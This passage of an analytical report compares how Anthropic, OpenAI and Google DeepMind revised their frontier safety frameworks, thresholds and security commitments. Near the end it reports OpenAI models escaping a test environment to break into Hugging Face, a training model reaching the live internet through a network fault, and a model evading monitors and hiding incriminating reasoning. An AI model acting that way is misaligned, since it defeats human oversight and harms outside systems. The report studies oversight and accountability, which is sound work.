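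| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | The ASL-3 Security Standard, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of models pursuing their own goals | Yes |
| AI R&D-5 | Speed up AI progress so much that effective compute grows about 1,000-fold in a year | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably a similar written case | Only in outline. ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states. |

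On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Obsolete, 2025) that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, which was not to release an ASL-3 model until it had defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked.

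This was a poor answer. In October 2024 Anthropic was still promising to write thresholds for ASL-4, and five months later it announced in the changelog that it was dropping a commitment to define the next level's evaluations. It would not have needed to drop that commitment if the earlier revision had already settled the matter. The change in vocabulary also makes the gap look larger, because if ASL-4 is purely a set of safeguards, then defining it means describing those safeguards, which Anthropic had not done.

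After the article appeared, Anthropic gave Obsolete a better answer, saying that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this to the article but pointed out that the company had also promised warning-sign evaluations, which the policy did not include.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, had meanwhile relied on Lovely's article to accuse the company of reaching ASL-3 without defining ASL-4, and of quietly dropping its promise to do so. An Anthropic employee replied that this was false, pointing to the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds and saying that the company had tested Opus 4 against both before releasing it. The tests were in the system card, a report Anthropic publishes with a model. Samin retracted his accusation and apologised. He remembered the original promise as being about thresholds, not safeguards.

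Samin was wrong to suggest that Anthropic had defined nothing, but the rest of his complaint was sound. The company had withdrawn the promise less than two months earlier and had not said so on its website. The employee who replied to him did not address either point. AI R&D-4 was also a weak example of an ASL-4 threshold, and a much worse one than CBRN-4, because AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic said it now had.

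Anthropic would have broken its 2023 promise to "define ASL-4" if the definition had to include the safeguards. If the promise covered only capabilities and evaluations, Anthropic may have done most of what it had promised, since it published the CBRN-4 threshold in March and had tests for it by May. The wording did not clearly require the company to include those tests in the policy. But the tests were due before Anthropic continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, not just before release. Outsiders don't know when that point came for Opus 4, or when the March security standard began to apply to it.

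The promise is therefore more accurately described as "replaced" than as "broken" or "outdated". Anthropic changed it through its official procedure before the release, and the policy then in force did not require the company to have described the ASL-4 safeguards. Lovely was right that Anthropic had abandoned an early public commitment. The new commitment was weaker because it no longer required Anthropic to prepare its next set of tests before training a model that might need them.

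### The split in the AI research threshold

In March 2025 Anthropic also divided its threshold for AI research in two. Under version 2.0, a model crossed the single threshold if it could either replace an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. In both cases Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, and it expected to require a higher standard that would stop theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration."

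In version 2.1, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into AI R&D-4, for replacing an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for dramatic acceleration. AI R&D-4 still required the ASL-3 Security Standard, so the binding minimum for automating entry-level research did not change. But Anthropic no longer said it expected such a model to need protection against states.

The expectation in version 2.0 gave a security team reason to start preparing for attacks by states before the company automated its junior researchers. Under version 2.1, the team could wait for AI R&D-5. Once Anthropic had ASL-3 security for Opus 4, crossing AI R&D-4 would not oblige it to add any protection against theft. Anthropic's early outline of ASL-4 in 2023, which it acknowledged was speculative, had included models whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Greenblatt's objection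 that theft matters at AI R&D-4 is close to this earlier view.

In other respects the split made the policy stricter. The minimum security standard for dramatic acceleration rose from ASL-3 to ASL-4. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic now required a written case about models pursuing their own goals, which it had previously only expected to require. Anthropic had also warned in version 2.0 that it would specify the safeguards more precisely later.

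### Why an unwritten standard matters

Some safeguards take longer to build than a model takes to train. In its 2023 outline, Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 security would have to make stealing the model prohibitively expensive for a state, even one helped by a significant number of employees and the model itself. It thought this would probably require new security research and "multiple years of advance planning." If so, a description of ASL-4 written just before Anthropic trained a model that needed it would come years too late for the people building the protections.

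Engineers can do some useful work without a definition, since tighter control over access to the weights would help meet almost any standard. But "protect against theft by states" leaves unclear whether they must stop a state that has recruited one engineer, or ten. They also cannot easily request a budget, or persuade researchers to accept slower work, to meet a requirement that nobody has written. For ASL-3, Anthropic had listed the attackers it meant to stop and estimated what share of its staff the work would occupy.

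Leaving a standard undefined also protects a company from criticism. Greenblatt could show that Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 standard because he had two footnotes to compare, but nobody could make the same complaint about ASL-4. Under version 2.1, Anthropic could have waited until it knew which protections it could manage and then written a standard to match them, without appearing to lower its requirements. The policy still did not define the ASL-4 safeguards in February 2026, when Anthropic removed ASL-4 from it.

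Describing safeguards early can also commit a company to measures that turn out to be useless by the time it needs them. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post at first found the security standard in version 2.0 too vague, but was persuaded that binding companies to specific measures would waste resources, because nobody yet knew which ones would matter most. The commenter thought that strong versions of the looser approach needed outside auditors.

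Anthropic gave a different reason for dropping the promise. It argued that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so a rule about defining the next level would add needless complexity. The mismatch between AI R&D-4's number and its safeguards supports this argument. A model can be advanced in biology and well behind in AI research, so it doesn't reach the next level at a single moment.

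Reconsidering the whole list can also reveal dangers that a promise about ASL-4 might not cover. In version 2.1, for example, Anthropic was still studying whether models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks needed a threshold.

But the argument is about grouping thresholds, and Anthropic could have kept a deadline without grouping them. CBRN-4 comes after CBRN-3 whatever happens in AI research. The company could have promised to describe the safeguards for the next threshold in each field before training a model that might cross the current one. For biological weapons, that would have meant describing the CBRN-4 safeguards before training Opus 4 to the point where Anthropic could no longer rule out CBRN-3.

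## Anthropic's 2026 revisions of thresholds and future safeguards

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite that leaves out the unfinished ASL-4 standards. Anthropic had expected to require itself to protect against theft by states, but in the new version it instead recommends this protection to the whole industry. The company amended the new policy four times by July, rewording a capability threshold in three of those amendments.

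### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centres on a table that pairs each threshold with protections. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and another lists what it believes every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

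| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when safeguards are inadequate | A general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without them | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Models that could help novices make known weapons | The ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards | Protections at least as strong as the existing ASL-3 ones |
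| Models that could help skilled teams make advanced weapons | Probably the ASL-4 standards, still undefined | ASL-3-strength protections for more kinds of use. Protection against theft by states is an industry recommendation. |
| Models that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | The ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case about models pursuing their own goals | No threshold |
| Models that could double the pace of AI progress | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably a written case | Safety goals that Anthropic sets itself. Protection against theft by states is an industry recommendation. |

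In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI took this to imply that the company would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable, and noted that version 3.0 no longer includes the sentence.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies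 when several companies are equally advanced and one of them has poor safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

According to GovAI, Anthropic began with strict requirements under version 2.2 and could use the escape clause to lower them if competitors were lax. Now it begins with modest requirements and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it is well ahead.

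Anthropic can still pause by choice. It made this explicit in April, and wrote in the July version that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither promise applies. On 30 November, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic may have been following the policy rather than going beyond it, since it had activated part of its RSP by 19 November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article that relays the Financial Times.

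Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 measures, which it now defines as those it announced in May 2025 rather than by listing the attackers they must stop. It may replace them with others that are at least as robust. The baseline is therefore the security Anthropic had after it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers.

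For models that could help novices, Anthropic asks less of the industry than of itself. It recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", which was roughly the aim of ASL-2. For models that could help expert teams make new weapons, or double the pace of AI progress, it suggests far stricter security, close to the SL4 level defined by the research organisation RAND. GovAI describes SL4 as protection against theft by states. For models that could speed up AI research this much, Anthropic also recommends controls on the insiders with the most access, including a company's chief executive.

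In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that under this design, Anthropic's safeguards fall short by its own account if it does less than it recommends, because it presents the recommendations as what it would take to keep the world safe. Anthropic would probably accept this, since it argues that one company's safeguards can't keep the world safe in any case.

### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

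When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. By early 2026, they passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

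The old policy already covered ambiguous evidence through the precautionary rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, and the company says the ASL-3 protections proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't explain why the policy had to change. It becomes a more serious problem if the next protections are very expensive, because Anthropic would have to pay for them without evidence strong enough to make anyone else do the same.

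Anthropic had expected governments to help at that stage, but it wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had made little progress at the US federal level. It feared that if it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to plan for. Karnofsky makes a fuller case for revising commitments for such reasons.

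The company also argued that one developer might find the higher requirements impossible to meet alone. As an illustration, it cited RAND's description of SL5, security against top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible". The requirement Anthropic moved was the old ASL-4 Security Standard, which GovAI equates with SL4, one level lower. RAND's judgement of SL5 suggests that Anthropic would eventually have struggled to meet its requirements, but it does not establish that the next one was impossible to meet.

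Anthropic wrote that it could instead have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". Because it published a demanding version as a recommendation, readers can see how far its own protections fall short. But Anthropic is no longer required to meet that version, whereas even a weak ASL-4 would have been binding.

### How the Roadmap and the Risk Reports work

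Anthropic wants two new documents to serve the purpose of the old obligations. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), misuse safeguards and public policy. One early goal was to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. The goals are public, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress.

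Unlike the old safeguards, a Roadmap goal has a calendar date. A model may therefore become dangerous months before a goal is due, and Anthropic doesn't have to hold the model back until the goal is met.

Anthropic can change the Roadmap's goals, but it pledges to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It hopes this expectation will push it to do work that conflicts with commercial priorities. If Karnofsky's remarks about feasibility explain the insider amendment of May 2025, that amendment is the kind of change Anthropic now says it will try to avoid. However, the pledge covers only the Roadmap's goals, so it does not stop Anthropic from raising a capability threshold in the policy itself.

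It also allows priorities to change. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a security project by four and a half months, saying that another goal would do more for safety in the meantime. The company keeps an archive of former goals with their original wording and target dates, and explains what happened to them.

The other document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. In the report, Anthropic must set out the evidence about what its models can do, describe its protections, and discuss whether it has crossed a threshold. Where relevant, it must also assess whether it meets the corresponding industry recommendation. It must list any Roadmap goals it changed or missed and explain whether the benefits of its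 models justify the remaining risk.

This last requirement changes how Anthropic decides whether to release a model. Under version 2.2, its safeguards had to meet a written standard. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a model that poses a high risk, provided they explain why they think the benefits justify the risk. If their case depends heavily on the risks that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust can therefore veto such a report, whereas Anthropic only has to consult it on changes to the policy.

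A Risk Report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not properly judge the risk. GovAI welcomed the reports, especially their coverage of internal models, but objected that they rest mostly on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. Thezvi considered the reports among the more important parts of the new policy. But he described version 3.0 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company.

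Anthropic has since strengthened this oversight in some ways and loosened it in others. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version. The same update narrowed the group entitled to see the unredacted report from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some information important to the assessment was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

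### The AI research threshold

In the rewrite, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. It kept only the test it had used for AI R&D-5, whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to produce an affirmative case, its term for the written case about models pursuing their own goals.

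Anthropic had anticipated the difficulty and promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess whether a model might secretly undermine the people and systems that rely on it. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report on the day it announced its decision about the threshold.

Anthropic was therefore already doing much of the work an affirmative case would have involved, and removing the threshold two weeks later probably saved it little effort, but the removal ended its obligation to reach a particular conclusion. GovAI describes the affirmative case as an explanation of how Anthropic had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and notes that version 3.0 no longer commits the company to producing one. A similar "strong argument" is now an industry recommendation.

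Anthropic kept part of the old requirement under a new threshold for sabotage. The threshold applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act covertly, so that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe is plausible. Because the threshold depends partly on how people use a model, it could apply before a model can replace a junior researcher. Once it applies, Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will be able to make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage.

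In practice, Anthropic has continued to make the argument at length. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that covers misaligned models defends eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also has a section on ways Anthropic might be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is more than the policy strictly requires, and it includes much of the substance of the old affirmative case.

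Anthropic later reworded the remaining AI research threshold twice. Readers had pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, explained that the company meant the pace, which would not necessarily double if researchers became twice as productive.

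A model would now cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It could also cross if Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. In that case, it also had to be plausible that automated research accounted for much of the doubling and that the trend could lead to even faster progress. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, though it acknowledged in the changelog that some were substantive.

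The second rewording, in version 3.4 of 8 July, made the threshold harder to reach. The pace must now also be double the fastest Anthropic has observed over an extended period without significant help from AI. Suppose the fastest such pace was 10 points a year on some measure of ability, and that progress would now be 6 points a year without AI's help but is 12 with it. A pace of 12 meets the April wording because it is twice 6, but it doesn't meet the July wording, which also requires twice 10, or 20.

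Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems increasingly speed up their own development. If AI's contribution merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, Anthropic would not expect progress to accelerate. That is a good reason to exclude cases where the overall pace is constant or falling. But the new rule also excludes moderate acceleration, such as the example's 20% increase over the previous record pace.

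Anthropic's two promises to delay, and its obligation to seek outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, also apply only to models past this threshold, so raising the threshold postpones them too. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections. AI R&D-4 had been one such earlier threshold, though it was not easily measured.

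### The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons

On 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for models that help make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Two weeks later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that CB-2 had not been crossed. It also wrote there that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

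Anthropic published a redline with version 3.3. The changes to the threshold do not all point in the same direction.

| | Until 26 May | From 26 May | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model contributes | It can "significantly help" | It can "functionally substitute for" scarce human expertise | Harder to cross |
| Which work it covers | Creating or obtaining a weapon and using it | The whole process, from designing a new agent to spreading it | Harder to cross |
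| Who uses it | Threat actors, for example a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Unclear |
| How much damage is possible | Far more than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19, or more | Easier to cross |

Version 3.4 lowers the bar for damage in a footnote and lists no further change to this threshold. Other footnotes in that version describe a well-resourced team as one with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. They put the number of world-leading specialists in the hundreds.

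The main difference is that the old threshold covered models that significantly help a team, while the new one covers models that can replace a leading specialist. A model that saves a capable team months of work on a weapon may help it significantly, but it does not cross the new threshold if the team still needs a leading specialist to finish. Anthropic's remark about Mythos 5 is very close to the old wording about help, so under that wording the company could not easily have argued that the model gave too little. It would probably have had to argue that the weapons in question could not do far more damage than COVID-19, or that the model's help did not extend to making and using them.

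Either argument might have succeeded. Significant help with an ordinary pathogen would not have met the old standard for damage, so Anthropic could have reached the same judgement under both wordings. The remark in the system card also makes it a serious possibility that Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold but not the new one, though it doesn't specify how destructive the weapons would be.

In another system card, for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification of what it had always intended. It adds that its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also hold for the new one. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, quotes the passage in its record *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* and points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

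Even if Anthropic is right, its statement does not settle the question about Mythos 5. It means that a model that was safely below the old threshold is also below the new one, but the question is whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. The statement is also not obviously true of every argument. An argument that a model could help with a weapon as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, would have shown that the model was below the old threshold but would not show that it is below the new one.

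Some evidence supports calling the change a clarification. The corresponding threshold in version 2.2, CBRN-4, concerned a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists coming close to a world-class, state-backed weapons team. The May wording, which refers to recent PhDs and scarce specialists, is closer to CBRN-4 than the February wording was. Anthropic may have written the threshold too loosely in the February rewrite and then restored its earlier meaning. The dates do not establish why it made the change when it did.

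The judgement in June had much smaller consequences than it would have had a year earlier. Under version 2.2, crossing CBRN-4 would probably have triggered the ASL-4 standards. By June, crossing CB-2 committed Anthropic to applying protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and advising policymakers on how to detect them. Anthropic would also have had to discuss in its next Risk Report whether its security met the recommended level of roughly SL4.

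## What other developers did when safeguards or standards were late

OpenAI and xAI have each had trouble with standards or dates they set themselves, though their problems were not always the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI settled one disputed requirement by interpreting it in its own favour, and later in 2026 it held back several models while it built stronger protections. xAI published its safety framework more than three months late. Google DeepMind has no documented shortfall and has raised a security standard, but it has described such standards as recommendations, so it cannot be late in meeting them.

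### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sorted models into four risk levels and rated each model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. The company could amend the framework, but no clause let it relax these limits because a competitor had weaker ones.

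OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the first version that April, lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

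Anthropic's escape clause had no such minimum. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the competitor's safeguards, so if the competitor has almost none, OpenAI needs only slightly more. The condition about overall risk may not help much either, because a second unprotected model adds less danger than the first. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, the group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. A competitor's poor safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision, and it isn't clear that OpenAI would have to announce this.

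The 2025 revision made the framework stricter in at least one respect. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any model could do. The new wording requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI has to act sooner. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better, but also found that OpenAI seldom specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

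Nobody has shown that OpenAI changed the framework because it was failing to meet the requirements. The company wrote at the time that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, though it expected this to change soon.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI said in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached High but could not rule it out.

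For such a model, the framework listed security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions. The dispute was about the misalignment safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company did take steps against misuse by training the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

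Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

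The most direct reading of the framework supports the critics. The list of safeguards for High cybersecurity models includes misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", without any condition about autonomy. That condition appears in the next column of the same table, where OpenAI describes two dangers: criminals using the model to attack others, and a model with long-range autonomy getting around OpenAI's own controls. One could reasonably infer that the misalignment safeguards were meant only for the second danger, but the framework does not state this.

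Another table gives OpenAI some support. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model rated High or Critical in some area also has long-range autonomy. That entry would add little if every model rated High in cybersecurity already needed such safeguards.

The framework can also be read to mean that the requirement applied but OpenAI could have met it fairly easily. It accepts several kinds of argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would have had to establish for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on indirect tests, and that the company had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

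OpenAI took precautions against cybersecurity risks because it could not rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability. It could not firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it left out the safeguards for it because there was no clear evidence that the model had that capability.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had not admitted departing from its plan or updated the plan before the release. Outsiders also get less notice from an interpretation in a system card than from an amendment. Anthropic published its exclusion of some insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI published its interpretation with the model. No regulator is known to have found a violation, and California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

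### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and treated as High in cybersecurity, and a more capable, unreleased model.

The attack raised the question of whether OpenAI should already have stopped development. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (2026), several critics argued that the models appeared to have reached that level.

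A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. This fits the incident better, though OpenAI could dispute that the method was new or the target well defended. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models at High. It named Sol, but not the unreleased model.

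Johnston also returned to the February dispute, arguing that the misalignment safeguards now seemed necessary even on OpenAI's interpretation, because the models in the attack had reportedly worked independently for days. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. The model that escaped was among those unmonitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

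This is the best evidence that OpenAI fell short of its framework, but it is not conclusive. The framework required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could argue that a security test is not a deployment. The company had stronger safeguards on its public products at the time, and it believes they would have prevented the attack.

### Astra and the models OpenAI held back

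OpenAI faced the Critical threshold more directly a few weeks later, with a model called Astra that had not taken part in the attack. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders therefore know when the stricter rules began to matter for Astra, but Anthropic has not published the equivalent date for Opus 4.

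OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that a significant number of tasks were still on hold. The company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had postponed its largest planned run.

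Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, on the effect. Staff had to bring their training runs up to the requirements, and until then "people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Researchers who wanted their results therefore had a reason to finish the security work, which is how a forcing function is supposed to work. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place.

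On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. The framework already listed limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, so this restriction was a way of meeting the requirement.

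The restrictions could also affect ordinary customers. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's own tests gave some grounds for confidence. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to break in in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

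But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI had made monitoring mandatory only weeks earlier and was now relying on it for Astra, where it worked less well.

It is also hard to judge whether OpenAI followed its framework. In April 2025, the company had not defined the safeguards for Critical models and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced a revision in August 2026 but released Astra without presenting a new version, and it does not appear to have published one by mid-November. Anthropic had also left its ASL-4 safeguards unwritten, but it had once promised to define that level in advance, whereas OpenAI had only said it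 expected to update its framework.

OpenAI may think it specified the necessary safeguards in its August announcements, and the framework did not require it to publish them in any particular form. If that is right, it could continue the work that met the new controls. If the announcements did not set a Critical standard, the rule required a complete halt once Astra reached the threshold, but OpenAI stopped only part of the work.

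OpenAI held back twice more after Astra's release. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the company's network settings to reach the live internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It explained in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

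### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI has announced its new rules publicly, and it began applying them before writing them into the framework. Nearly all the changes it has described made its requirements stricter.

| Subject | Before the attack | Afterwards | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Concentrated on internal coding agents and frontier training runs | Mandatory for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Raised |
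| Internet access | Some research runs could use tools that reached the internet | No live internet access when training frontier models | Raised |
| Code written by models | Less isolation from OpenAI's other systems | Stronger isolation | Raised |
| Evidence of alignment | Main alignment techniques used at fewer stages of training | Stronger evidence needed throughout training, and a test that can block internal use | Raised |
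| Text of the Preparedness Framework | Safeguards for Critical models undefined | Revision announced | Unknown |

OpenAI reported that these changes significantly delayed its research, and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. There is some evidence that the monitoring works. When the company replayed the records of the July attack, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In live use, the system flagged the 20 September escape within 15 minutes.

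eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* identified the bigger test as whether the next framework would make these emergency measures permanent. Until it does, OpenAI may be able to drop one of them without going through the framework's procedure for amendments. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework might not cover them either.

The Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The 2023 framework gave the team specific duties, but the 2025 version does not assign it any by name. Splitting up the team would therefore not have changed a written requirement, though it could have affected how well the company met its requirements.

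### Google DeepMind's recommended security levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company has published four versions since May 2024. The first described security measures of different strengths, and the second, published in February 2025, matched one to each threshold.

Google DeepMind presented these levels as advice for the whole industry. When it announced the second version, it called them its assessment of the minimum security that "the field of frontier AI should apply" to such models (Google DeepMind, 2025). It added that its own security might exceed these levels in some respects. A year later, Anthropic similarly turned protection against theft by states into a recommendation to all developers.

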